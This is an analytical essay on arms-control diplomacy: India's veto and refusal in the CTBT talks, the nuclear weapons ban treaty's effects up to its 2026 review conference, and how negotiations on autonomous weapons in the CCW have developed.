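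India's position hardened in mid-1995. In May the NPT's members made the treaty permanent without setting a deadline for disarmament, which shocked Indian officials and analysts who had expected a harder fight. A new Chinese test and France's decision to resume testing then gave Indian critics of the test ban more arguments. India also had an election due in 1996, and no party wanted to look weak on nuclear weapons.

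In January 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, proposed that the treaty take effect only after all its members had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. India also wanted to ban laboratory methods of improving warheads. These included subcritical tests, in which scientists set off conventional explosives around nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.

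Many other governments also wanted a deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons, and more than a hundred non-aligned states had called for one in October 1995. Mexico, Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria usually took the stronger line, while South Africa, Chile and Egypt tended to prefer gradual steps. But delegates had expected India to ask for disarmament language in the preamble, which creates no duties, and India surprised its partners by making the deadline a condition of entry into force. In June thirteen non-aligned states proposed a preamble that called for talks on elimination with "agreed time-frames". Britain, France and the United States rejected it. In August, 28 of the conference's 30 non-aligned members put the deadline into a separate programme to eliminate nuclear weapons by 2020 and stopped holding up the test ban over it.

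India had a smaller demand to fall back on. On 20 August Ghose told the conference that India had never wanted a rigid timetable, only a commitment that could lead to negotiations on eliminating nuclear weapons "within a reasonable span of time". But India had announced two months earlier that it could not sign the treaty in its existing form. The Western nuclear powers had already said that they would not strengthen the preamble unless India promised to sign, so each side was waiting for the other to concede first.

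### How the ban came to cover every explosion

A different absolute demand succeeded in the same talks. The nuclear powers all said they wanted a comprehensive ban, but most wanted to exempt small explosions, which help scientists check and refine warheads. The United States wanted a limit equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, Britain about 45 kilograms, Russia ten tonnes and France between 100 and 300 tonnes. China named no figure but wanted to keep the right to set off explosions for peaceful purposes such as mining. They bargained in private for more than a year without agreeing.

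In March 1995 Australia proposed banning "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". In June India offered a stricter text that tried to define an explosion. Australian, British and German diplomats derided it, partly because it would have made governments responsible for places they did not control.

By then the Pentagon was pressing to allow tests of up to 500 tonnes. In early August scientists advising the American government reported that such small tests would add little to the safety of existing warheads. Consumers in several countries were boycotting French wine over the planned tests in the Pacific. France accepted a complete ban on 10 August, and President Bill Clinton did so the next day. Britain followed in September and Russia formally in May 1996. Clinton also promised the weapons laboratories well-funded research without explosions, and reserved the right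 to leave the treaty if scientists could no longer vouch for a critical warhead.

The nuclear powers could accept a limit of zero on test explosions because the United States, at least, had a substitute for small ones, and because any higher limit would have favoured one power over another. Non-nuclear states could also argue that a complete ban would be easier to check. None of this applied to India's proposed deadline for eliminating nuclear weapons, because the nuclear powers saw no substitute for them.

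### The list of 44 states

Most governments paid little attention to the rule on entry into force until 1996. Japan had suggested requiring 30 ratifications, and Australia and Indonesia had suggested 60. Russia, China and Britain wanted to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan, the three nuclear-capable states outside the NPT, because they saw the test ban largely as a way to restrain those three. Naming them might have seemed to recognise them as nuclear powers, so negotiators looked for a longer list that included them.

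In May the chairman of the talks, Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, proposed a list of 37 states that would host certain monitoring facilities. India withdrew its monitoring stations on 26 June, which would have taken it off the list. Two days later Ramaker issued a new list of 44 states that took part in the conference and had nuclear reactors, and India was on it.

Several governments had wanted a way for the treaty to take effect despite a holdout. Ramaker had suggested that after five years 75 ratifications might be enough, but China, Russia, Pakistan and Britain turned this down. George Perkovich, an American specialist on nuclear politics in South Asia, had warned in a memo that requiring India's ratification would be self-defeating if India was unlikely to sign. Clinton talked to Britain's prime minister, John Major, and the British government told its ambassador to be more flexible,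 but the instruction came too late.

India therefore got its veto from governments that wanted to bind it to the treaty. Ghose objected most strongly to the 44-state rule, because she thought it pressed a sovereign country to join against its will. She proposed a threshold of 65 ratifications instead, but the negotiators refused to reopen the text. They did reopen it for China, which wanted inspections to be harder to approve. China was close to signing and the United States badly wanted its signature, whereas India had already refused to sign.

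### From Geneva to the General Assembly

In August India blocked the treaty in the Conference on Disarmament. With Iran's support it then blocked even a procedural report that left out the text. India's representative later said that his government would have let the treaty go forward if it had not included the 44-state rule.

At the last meeting, the Belgian ambassador used a speech of thanks to ask for the text to be issued as an official conference document, and the president agreed before anyone could object. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, in a resolution sponsored by 127 states. On 10 September the Assembly adopted the treaty by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions. Only Bhutan and Libya voted with India. Ghose said that India would never sign, "not now, nor later", but Iran signed within three weeks.

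India's veto in Geneva delayed the treaty's adoption by about three weeks. India is also one of the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and its refusal to do so has helped to keep the treaty out of force for thirty years.

### Sanctions, then an exemption

In May 1998 a new Indian government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) carried out nuclear tests, and Pakistan followed the same month. The United States cut off aid and arms sales and opposed international loans to both countries. Japan froze new aid, and the UN Security Council told India and Pakistan to stop testing and join the CTBT and the NPT.

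Almost immediately after its 1998 nuclear tests, India offered to consider accepting parts of the CTBT. It had much less to lose by joining once it had tested. That September, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee told the General Assembly that India wanted to finish talks on joining so that it would not delay the treaty beyond September 1999. But in October 1999 the US Senate voted against ratification, and NTI writes that many governments felt "off the hook" or let down. India did not sign. Washington lifted most of the remaining sanctions in September 2001.

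In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civil nuclear trade. The main obstacle was the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on rules for nuclear exports. The group had formed in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. On 6 September 2008 it exempted India from the rule that a buyer without recognised nuclear-weapon status must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to drop their objections. India promised to put its civil reactors under inspection and to continue its voluntary halt to testing, a political promise to do what the CTBT would have required by law. It kept its weapons and gained access to the trade that the NPT offers to states that forgo them. In 2014 Australia, which had carried the CTBT to the General Assembly, agreed to sell India uranium.

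Pakistan also refused the treaty and tested, but it received no exemption, so India's exemption should not be read as a reward for holding out. India had a much larger economy and a better record on nuclear exports, and the United States wanted it as a counterweight to China. Holding out did leave India freer to test in 1998. If it had signed in 1996, the tests would have broken a commitment to respect the treaty's purpose, and it might not have carried them out.

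### Principle or cover

One interpretation is that India lost a vote but kept an option it sincerely thought it might need. The other is that its government wanted the bomb and used the demand for a deadline as a respectable excuse to refuse to sign.

There is substantial evidence that India's demand for a deadline was an excuse. India did not insist on a deadline in 1994. In December 1995 the *New York Times* reported apparent test preparations at India's desert site. When China asked for a right to peaceful explosions, India proposed extending it to states that had already carried one out, which would have included India because of its 1974 test. According to later reports cited by Johnson, Vajpayee authorised tests as soon as he first became prime minister in May 1996, but he lost office after twelve days. India then gave national security as a reason for refusing the treaty, although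 it had told the same conference in March that its security did not require nuclear weapons. It also sought to put its deadline in the rule on entry into force, the one place where the nuclear powers were certain to reject it.

Still, the government that refused the treaty did not test, and India had been asking for a test ban since before it had a sizeable nuclear programme. When a reporter at a United Nations press briefing in August 1996 mentioned the charge that India had gone back on its word, India's representative recalled the 1954 proposal. *India and the CTBT negotiations*, from the Indian research institute NIAS, adds that technology sanctions had left India with little trust in the other side. Mistry puts most weight on domestic politics and thinks India could have signed if the treaty had been ready in 1994 or early 1995, when the government was secure.

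He also cites a 1994 poll of the Indian elite. A third wanted nuclear weapons openly. Another 57 per cent wanted to keep the option without using it, and more than half of those would have given it up for a disarmament deadline. About a third of the elite held the position that India took in Geneva. The demand for a deadline seems to have been sincere for some Indians and convenient for others, and both groups could support the same refusal. A government risks little by making such a demand if it is sure the demand will be rejected. The nuclear powers never offered a deadline, so nobody could find out which group would have prevailed.

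### Whether a state without a weapons programme could have held out

Most of the 44 states whose ratification the treaty required had no weapons programme, but any of them could formally keep it from taking effect. Indonesia delayed its ratification until 2012, and Egypt has still not ratified.

But those states had much less to gain by refusing. As NPT members they had already promised not to build a bomb, so staying outside the CTBT gave them no freedom to test. India could fall back on a nuclear option that it could turn into an arsenal within two years, while Indonesia could fall back only on the status quo, in which the nuclear powers were less constrained than they would be under the treaty. Other governments offered India sanctions relief and nuclear trade because they wanted to limit a programme it already had. A state without such a programme would have the same veto but would probably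 get nothing in exchange for it.

Mexico is a closer model for such a state. It wanted a disarmament deadline as much as India said it did, and it coordinated the non-aligned proposal for the preamble. It signed the treaty even though that proposal failed. The preamble describes the treaty as limiting the improvement of nuclear weapons and as a "meaningful step" towards disarmament. This is weaker than Mexico's wording but stronger than the nuclear powers wanted.

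### What Australia, Sweden and the Netherlands won

| Demand | Main supporters | Final treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Ban every nuclear explosion, however small | Non-aligned states, Australia | Banned |
| Ban laboratory work on warheads | India, Indonesia | Not banned |
| Deadline for nuclear disarmament | India; thirteen non-aligned states, in the preamble only | No deadline |
| Ban preparations for a test | Sweden, Germany | Not banned |
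| Close the test sites | Iran | No such duty |
| Allow peaceful explosions | China | Banned unless members amend the treaty |
| Make inspections harder to approve | China | At least 30 votes needed on the executive council |
| Simple threshold for entry into force | Australia, Japan, later India | 44 named states must ratify |

Australia had the most influence on the wording, since its sentence became the treaty's central rule. It also led 41 other states at the 1995 NPT conference in questioning the value of peaceful explosions, which left China isolated. But because Australia opposed French tests in the Pacific, France blocked its ambassador from chairing a working group in 1995 and the whole negotiation in 1996.

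Sweden wrote the first full draft of the treaty in 1993. Two years later it became chair of the working group on verification after India turned down the job. Other delegations had urged India to accept, but it said its staff were overstretched. By declining, India gave up a say in the system that would monitor its neighbours. The Netherlands chaired the group on the treaty's basic rules in 1995 and the entire talks in 1996, so the Dutch chairman, Ramaker, decided which compromises went into the final text.

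All three states got more of what they wanted in the text than India did, and none lost standing by asking for less. Australia and Sweden did not get the rule on entry into force that they wanted, and Ramaker accepted a list he disliked because Russia, China and Britain insisted. Moderate states could shape the ban itself but could not stop the nuclear powers from adding a condition that might keep it from ever becoming binding. It is not clear that India's harder line helped the moderate states. The non-aligned campaign against small explosions did help them, but India was one of many states in it, and the wording India proposed was not adopted.

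### The treaty in late 2026

The CTBT was still not in force in December 2026. In October 2009, NTI counted nine missing ratifications among the 44 states that must ratify the treaty before it takes effect. Indonesia has since ratified, but Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it wanted to match the United States, so the number was nine again. India's signature alone would no longer make much difference, because the United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

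The ban has still had a large effect on conduct. States carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests before 1996. Between the treaty's opening for signature and late 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have set off a nuclear explosion, and India and Pakistan stopped after 1998. The monitoring network operates even though the treaty is not in force, and some 20 of its stations detected North Korea's first test in 2006. Some of the restraint in testing would have happened anyway, since four of the five recognised nuclear powers had suspended testing before the talks began. India's deadline had no visible effect on any of them.

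The restraint now looks less secure. In October 2025 President Donald Trump said he had ordered the United States to resume nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not include nuclear explosions. President Vladimir Putin asked his officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. American officials have also accused Russia and China of secretly setting off very small explosions, which both deny. On-site inspections under the treaty might settle such a dispute, but they cannot be used until the treaty takes effect. If one of the large powers resumed testing, India, which never signed the treaty, could follow without having to withdraw a signature, but a test would endanger the nuclear trade it has had since 2008.

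## Whether a nuclear ban without the nuclear powers changed anything

All five recognised nuclear powers signed the CTBT, but it still cannot take effect. The TPNW has been in force since 22 January 2021, but none of the nine states with nuclear weapons has signed it or helped to write it. Its sponsors expected this, having decided several years earlier to stop bargaining with those states and to prohibit the weapons without them.

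### From a humanitarian question to a ban

The campaign began with a request that almost any government could accept. In 2010 the NPT's members, including the five nuclear powers, expressed concern about the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of using nuclear weapons. Norway then invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss what a nuclear explosion would do to people and whether anyone could help the survivors. The five stayed away, complaining that the meeting would distract from practical steps, but 127 states came. Mexico held a second conference in February 2014, which drew 146 states, and Austria held a third in Vienna that December, which drew 158, including the United States and Britain.

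At the end of the Vienna conference, Austria issued its own pledge and asked other governments to endorse it. The pledge's supporters promised to pursue "effective measures to fill the legal gap", as Fihn (2022) recalled in her *Address to the opening session of the First Meeting of States Parties*. The gap was that treaties banned biological and chemical weapons for everyone, while the NPT left five of its members free to keep nuclear weapons.

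Fewer states signed on as the commitments became more demanding. In 2015, 159 states, including Japan, joined a statement that nobody should ever use nuclear weapons again under any circumstances. Austria's pledge got 127 endorsements, 122 states voted for the treaty, and 75 have ratified or otherwise joined it. Norway, which had started the conference series, changed government in October 2013 and never endorsed the pledge. The decline is roughly what Downs and his colleagues would expect if deeper treaties attract fewer members. Most of the states that dropped out early were umbrella states.

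The ban's sponsors gave up on bargaining with the nuclear powers because it had already failed. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the move to open negotiations in 2016. Four of the six had belonged to the New Agenda Coalition, which won an "unequivocal undertaking" on disarmament from the nuclear powers in 2000, but the practical steps attached to it collapsed. Many non-aligned states would have preferred a full disarmament convention, but that required the nuclear powers to agree to a timetable and admit inspectors. A prohibition was the one large measure that non-nuclear states could complete by themselves.

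They also chose a forum where nobody had a veto. In October 2016 a committee of the General Assembly voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to hold a conference under the Assembly's own rules, which let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance. Among the nuclear-armed states, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and Israel voted against, China, India and Pakistan abstained, and North Korea voted in favour. All nine stayed away when the talks opened in New York in March 2017. The American ambassador to the United Nations, Nikki Haley, explained why outside the hall, joined by about twenty allied diplomats.

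### A text written without its targets

The conference finished in about four weeks of meetings, and its sponsors got nearly everything they wanted. With the objectors absent, the text became stricter as the talks went on. The first draft did not forbid threatening to use nuclear weapons, but the final treaty does, after several non-aligned states asked for the change. That addition made it even harder for a state under an ally's nuclear protection to join.

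The Netherlands, whose parliament had insisted on taking part, was the only umbrella state in the negotiations. On 7 July 2017 it forced a vote, although others hoped to adopt the text by consensus, and it cast the only vote against. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, the Dutch said that the treaty conflicted with their NATO obligations, contained unverifiable provisions and might undermine the NPT. Singapore abstained after failing to get provisions it wanted. Sweden and Switzerland voted yes despite their doubts, and neither has joined the treaty. Moderate governments had little influence because the majority could reach two-thirds without them and no moderate government could bring in a nuclear power.

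A nuclear-armed state may join the ban treaty while it still has weapons. It must take them off operational status at once and destroy them within ten years, with up to five more for unexpected difficulties, under deadlines set at the members' first meeting in 2022, according to the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. No state with warheads helped set those deadlines. Judged by its wording, the ban is the greatest success in the nuclear record, but no nuclear-armed state had to concede anything to bring it about. The nuclear powers did accept Article VI of the NPT, which is much weaker.

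### Arsenals and what governments say about them

The world has nearly 3,000 fewer nuclear warheads than in 2017, almost entirely because the United States and Russia kept dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for military use has risen slightly. In March 2021, two months after the ban treaty took effect, Britain raised the ceiling on its stockpile from 225 warheads to 260. Russia began moving nuclear weapons into Belarus in 2023 and loosened its stated conditions for using them in 2024. Even Japan's government is considering an emergency exception to its rule against letting nuclear weapons into the country, according to *Japan to Skip Nuclear Ban Treaty Review* (Asagiri, 2026).

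The treaty's supporters have a better case when they point to what governments say. In June 2022 its members condemned all nuclear threats, "explicit or implicit". Five months later the leaders of the G20, with Russia's foreign minister present, called the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Russia's threats over Ukraine were probably enough to make most of the governments present want such a sentence anyway. But Indonesia, which chaired the summit, had signed the ban, as had Brazil, Mexico and South Africa, which also attended. The treaty's language could have entered the text through them.

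The nuclear powers have given up little by speaking against nuclear war and nuclear weapons. Asagiri describes a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 at which the leaders of the United States, China and Russia reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Xi Jinping added that nuclear weapons "must be completely banned and thoroughly destroyed". He had said something very similar in Geneva in 2017, and China's arsenal has grown quickly since.

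Voting at the United Nations on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has hardly changed. In 2018, 126 states supported a General Assembly resolution welcoming the treaty and 41 opposed it. In the following years, support stayed between about 120 and 130. The opponents are the nuclear-armed states and their allies, whom the campaign most needs to win over.

### Whether investors noticed

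A ban can also affect the companies that make the weapons, as Textron's exit from cluster munitions suggested. In January 2018 ABP, the pension fund for Dutch public employees and one of the largest in Europe, said it would sell its holdings in makers of nuclear weapons, although the Dutch government had voted against the treaty. Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign project that tracks such investments, counted 306 banks, insurers and funds financing the main producers in 2022 and 260 in 2024.

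However, total lending to and investment in nuclear weapons producers stayed above 700 billion dollars, so the producers evidently found other backers. Some exclusions also predate the treaty. Norway's state oil fund began refusing to invest in these companies in the mid-2000s.

Few European states have joined the treaty, which has limited its effect on investors there. In 2025 the European Commission proposed that the EU's sustainable-investment benchmarks exclude only weapons banned by treaties that most EU members have joined. That rule covers landmines and cluster munitions but not nuclear weapons, because Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU states in the TPNW.

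### Whether a government can talk its public out of the ban

Campaigners expect pressure to come from voters in democracies that rely on nuclear weapons, and experiments in the United States and Japan tested how firm that pressure would be. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) reports the American experiment, which surveyed 1,219 people in August 2019. A control group read no criticism of the treaty before answering, while everyone else read one of four messages against it. Three of the messages gave reasons the American government might use, and the fourth said that other people opposed the treaty.

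Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis, found no important errors and added separate results for men and women.

| Message | Change in support for joining, in percentage points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is weakly enforced and hard to verify | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| The United States needs the weapons against other nuclear powers | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
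| Other people oppose it | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| It would undermine the NPT | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |

Without a hostile message, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men favoured joining. Either of the two strongest messages would therefore have reduced a clear majority to slightly less than half. With standard errors of about 4.5 points, the overall effect of the NPT message is only marginally distinguishable from zero, and the small rise among men, which Daarstad and colleagues treat as a real surprise, looks like noise.

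The messages barely changed what people thought of nuclear weapons. An American government could therefore turn many of its voters against this treaty without improving their opinion of nuclear weapons. That is some comfort to people who care mainly about the stigma against the weapons, but a campaign that needs legislators to act cannot rely on support that a one-paragraph message can remove.

Japanese opinion was much firmer. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) surveyed 1,333 people and found about 75 per cent in favour of joining, 17.7 per cent opposed and 7.3 per cent undecided. Neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned the public against the ban. The paper concluded that Japan's government would be unable to avoid the treaty and would have to act to restore its credibility on disarmament.

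Seven years later, Japan has not joined the treaty. On 24 November 2026 its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced that it would not send an observer to the treaty's first review conference. *Japan Not to Attend N-Arms Ban Treaty Review Conference* (Jiji Press, 2026) quotes him as saying that attending "would send the wrong message" and that American nuclear protection was necessary as conditions in the region worsened. The mayor of Hiroshima replied that the decision went against the survivors' wishes. Japan is about as favourable a setting for the campaign as any umbrella state could be, and even there a large majority did not change policy, presumably because few people choose a government on this issue.

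Both surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2023) wonder what the American results would be if they repeated the experiment.

### Pressure on allies and signatories

On the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, Britain and France said that they would never join it and that it "clearly disregards the realities of the international security environment" (UN News, *UN conference adopts treaty banning nuclear weapons*, 2017). The Arms Control Association reported that they also said the treaty would not lead to "the elimination of a single nuclear weapon", and so far it has not.

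Sweden felt the most pressure not to sign the ban. It had voted to adopt the treaty, and its foreign minister, Margot Wallström, was sympathetic. In 2017 the American defence secretary, James Mattis, wrote to Sweden's defence minister warning that signing could harm military cooperation. An official inquiry advised against signing in January 2019, partly because of that cooperation, and in July Wallström announced that Sweden would not sign the treaty as it stood. Sweden was not yet in NATO, so the United States had less to withhold from it than from a treaty ally, but the risk to military cooperation still helped keep it from signing.

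American pressure on states that had already joined the treaty failed. In October 2020, when the treaty was a few ratifications short of the 50 it needed to take effect, the Trump administration wrote to governments that had joined. It told them they had made "a strategic error" and should withdraw, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (2020). None did, and the fiftieth ratification came within days. Most of these states did not depend on American nuclear protection, so Washington had little to threaten them with.

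The Philippines is the most useful exception to the idea that a state loses its alliance by joining the ban. It has a mutual defence treaty with the United States, ratified the ban in 2021, and two years later gave American forces access to four more bases. Washington wanted those bases because of China and did not make an issue of the ban. But the Philippines does not host nuclear weapons or take part in planning for their use, so joining required much less change than it would for Germany, which does both.

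For a few years, it seemed that umbrella states might settle on observing the treaty without joining it. Germany, Norway, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden all sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members, in Vienna in June 2022. The Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* reports that Germany told the meeting it could not join because the ban would conflict with its NATO membership, but promised "constructive dialogue". Belgium, Germany and Norway sent observers again in 2023.

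Kuramitsu (2025), in *TPNW States Confront Escalating Nuclear Dangers*, reports that the three NATO allies that had been observing skipped the third meeting in March 2025. A NATO diplomat told a Hiroshima newspaper that the allies had consulted one another and decided to stay away. Albania was the only member of the alliance to attend, and it left after the first day. Observing takes little effort and binds nobody, so the decision to stop suggests that the allies wanted to give the treaty no recognition. This could be a sign that the treaty embarrasses them. The ban's sponsors still meet these governments at NPT conferences and every year at the General Assembly, so the practical loss was small.

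### The first review conference

The members held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. They adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus (Arete News, *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside*, 2026). In the declaration, they rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence" and called on every other state to join (Jiji Press, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026). They also warned about artificial intelligence in nuclear command and early-warning systems, and asked the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control.

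All nine of those states boycotted the meeting. The Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists 75 full members, 26 states that have signed but not ratified, and 46 observers. Membership is growing slowly, from 73 full members in the spring of 2025. Perera (2026) writes in *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* that Djibouti, Mozambique and Madagascar signalled they would soon join.

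The most practical results concerned people harmed by nuclear explosions. The treaty requires members to help victims and clean up contaminated land on their own territory, and other members to assist them. In May 2026 the British think tank BASIC argued in *Preparing for the First Review Conference* that this work would be a key test of the treaty, and warned that too much attention to procedure might delay real help. The conference created a voluntary programme, run by the United Nations, to match affected communities with governments and organisations offering money. It postponed the international trust fund that many members had wanted. The 2025 meeting had already asked for a further report on the fund, and Perera says a new committee will now work on it.

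The delay has a lot to do with the absence from the treaty of the states whose more than 2,000 nuclear tests caused much of the damage. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, are both members. They have the primary duty to care for the victims and must ask for help from other states, most of which never had a nuclear programme. If the nuclear powers had joined, members could at least have asked the governments responsible to pay.

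Melissa Parke, who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said that the conference had still affected the nuclear powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans the week before, and France had expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference. Parke said both governments knew that the subject was central to the meeting. The timing suggests a link, but France passed its original compensation law in 2010, and British veterans had been campaigning for decades before the treaty existed. If the conference did play a part, it affected how two nuclear powers treat the victims of past tests, whom they can compensate without giving up any military capability.

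### Whether the ban damaged the NPT

In its 2020 letter, the United States also called the ban "dangerous" to the NPT. One fear is that governments will come to see the ban as a replacement for the older treaty and lose interest in it. Critics also object to the ban's inspection rules. The TPNW requires members to keep whatever inspection arrangements they had when it took effect, but not to accept the stricter inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency has offered since 1997. The NPT does not require those either, so critics say the drafters missed a chance to raise the standard.

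The ban does not appear to have seriously harmed the NPT. No state has left the NPT to rely on the ban, and NPT conferences have not broken down over it. Those of 2005 and 2015 failed before the ban existed. In 2022 Russia alone blocked the final document, because of passages about the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its forces had occupied. The United States, Britain and France were prepared to accept the draft's acknowledgement that the ban existed. The 2026 conference broke down over Iran.

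The reply that the NPT had already stalled is therefore well supported. The ban may still have deepened mistrust between umbrella states and the non-aligned, which would make a future bargain harder. That damage would be hard to see while no bargain is on offer. The argument about the NPT, which diplomats use so often, moved American survey respondents least.

### Standing with the majority

The states behind the ban have lost no visible standing among governments without nuclear weapons, and in some places have gained it. The campaign that worked with them won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017. United Nations Secretary-General António Guterres opened the 2026 NPT review conference by urging every country that had not ratified the ban treaty to do so, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Joining the ban has not shut states out of the NPT. Vietnam belongs to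 the ban, and its ambassador presided over the conference.

The ban treaty did little to change its members' conduct, because almost all of them had already promised in the NPT not to build a bomb, and many also belong to regional nuclear-free zones. Kazakhstan may be the member with the most to change. It leases Russia a range for testing missile systems, and the lease has continued although some critics think it breaks the treaty's rule against assisting nuclear activities.

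The nuclear powers no longer attend the ban sponsors' meetings. The United States and Britain sent delegations to Vienna in 2014, when the subject was still the effects of nuclear explosions, but have not attended any meeting of the treaty since. Defenders of the step-by-step approach can reasonably call this a loss caused by demanding a ban. The size of the loss is hard to judge, because neither government changed its policy after Vienna, and the states that sponsored the building-blocks approach instead of a ban obtained no reductions either.

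Germany is a good comparison because it had better access to Washington than Austria or Mexico could expect. In 2009 a new German government tried to get the remaining American nuclear bombs removed from the country. This was a small request, made within NATO by an important ally, and it did not call for a ban. Several allies objected, NATO decided in 2012 to keep the existing arrangement, and the United States has since replaced the bombs with a newer model.

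## How the majority's demand fared in the autonomous weapons talks

The nuclear ban's sponsors moved to a forum without a veto, and the nuclear powers stayed away. Most governments that want rules on autonomous weapons have instead worked inside the CCW since 2013, where any member, including the United States and Russia, can block a decision. They have also reduced their demand to win more support.

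### From a total ban to two tiers

In May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council, Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban on autonomous weapons. American drones had been attacking targets on its territory for years, although people piloted them remotely. India, Pakistan's rival, would also probably be able to afford autonomous weapons first. In the same years, Pakistan was still building nuclear weapons and was blocking talks on ending the production of fissile material for them, because it thought a halt would leave India ahead.

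That November the CCW's members agreed to hold an informal meeting on emerging technologies in lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Two more meetings followed, and in 2016 the members set up a formal group of government experts, which has met every year since 2017.

By 2020 about thirty states had called for a ban. Most were in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East, and Austria was the only EU member among them. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. In August 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed that the CCW negotiate a treaty to ensure "meaningful human control" over how weapons select and attack targets. The United States, Russia, Israel, Australia and South Korea objected, and the expert discussions continued without moving to treaty negotiations.

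A total ban also raised a practical problem for governments that might otherwise have been sympathetic. Many navies already have guns that detect and shoot down incoming missiles without a person approving each shot, and none wanted to give them up. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, recommended the two-tier approach, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) describes the two kinds as weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and weapons that target people. The restrictions would limit what the other weapons may attack, where and for how long, and would require a person to supervise them.

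The main newcomers were western European governments. In 2017 France and Germany had proposed only a political declaration. In July 2022 they joined Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden in a paper that proposed outlawing weapons that operate entirely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons. None of the seven had backed a total ban, and all accepted a partial one about a year after the ICRC proposed it, so the narrower demand probably helped. Pakistan also changed its position, and in 2023 proposed a treaty that combined prohibitions with regulations.

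These governments disagree about which weapons to ban. The ICRC's version would outlaw a drone that patrols an area and attacks any soldier it recognises. The European version might allow it if a commander had set the area, the time limit and the type of target. In a 2022 paper, China proposed an even narrower ban, on weapons with features that included killing indiscriminately and being impossible to stop once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China would give up almost nothing by banning it.

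Support still grew quickly. In February 2023, 32 Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations, according to an ICRC statement from that year. During one week of talks in March 2026, the number of states ready to negotiate on the experts' draft rose from just over 40 to more than 70, partly because a group of African states joined, according to the women's peace organisation WILPF. Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) counts 130 countries in favour of a new treaty, roughly four times as many as had called for a ban by 2020. The smaller demand attracted more states, which is the trade-off between depth and membership that Downs and his colleagues suggested, but it did not win over the United States, Russia or Israel.

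### The votes in the General Assembly

Since 2023 Austria has led a yearly resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | United States | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | A UN report on governments' views |
| November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | Consultations in New York |
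| November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Finish the experts' draft with a view to negotiations |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | Advance to negotiations in the CCW |

Support for Austria's resolutions on autonomous weapons stayed almost level as its request grew from a report to negotiations, whereas states dropped out of the nuclear campaign as the commitments became more demanding. Russia voted no every year, and India opposed only the first resolution. The United States switched from yes to no after President Trump returned to office, although the 2025 text was still far from a ban. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the five opponents in 2026 as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

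A resolution like this commits no government to anything, so it is easy to support. Fewer governments backed steps closer to a treaty. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW members ready to negotiate on the experts' draft before the November conference. Halfway through the conference, it counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, as Jurist reported. These counts cover different questions and groups of states, so they do not measure a decline in support. But they suggest that the 163 votes overstate how many governments would push for a treaty.

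### Competing plans for the November conference

The expert group's mandate ran out in 2026, so the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do next. In August the ICRC called the group's draft "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. In September the group adopted a final report by consensus, but only after American and Russian delegates deleted or weakened provisions that most other delegations supported.

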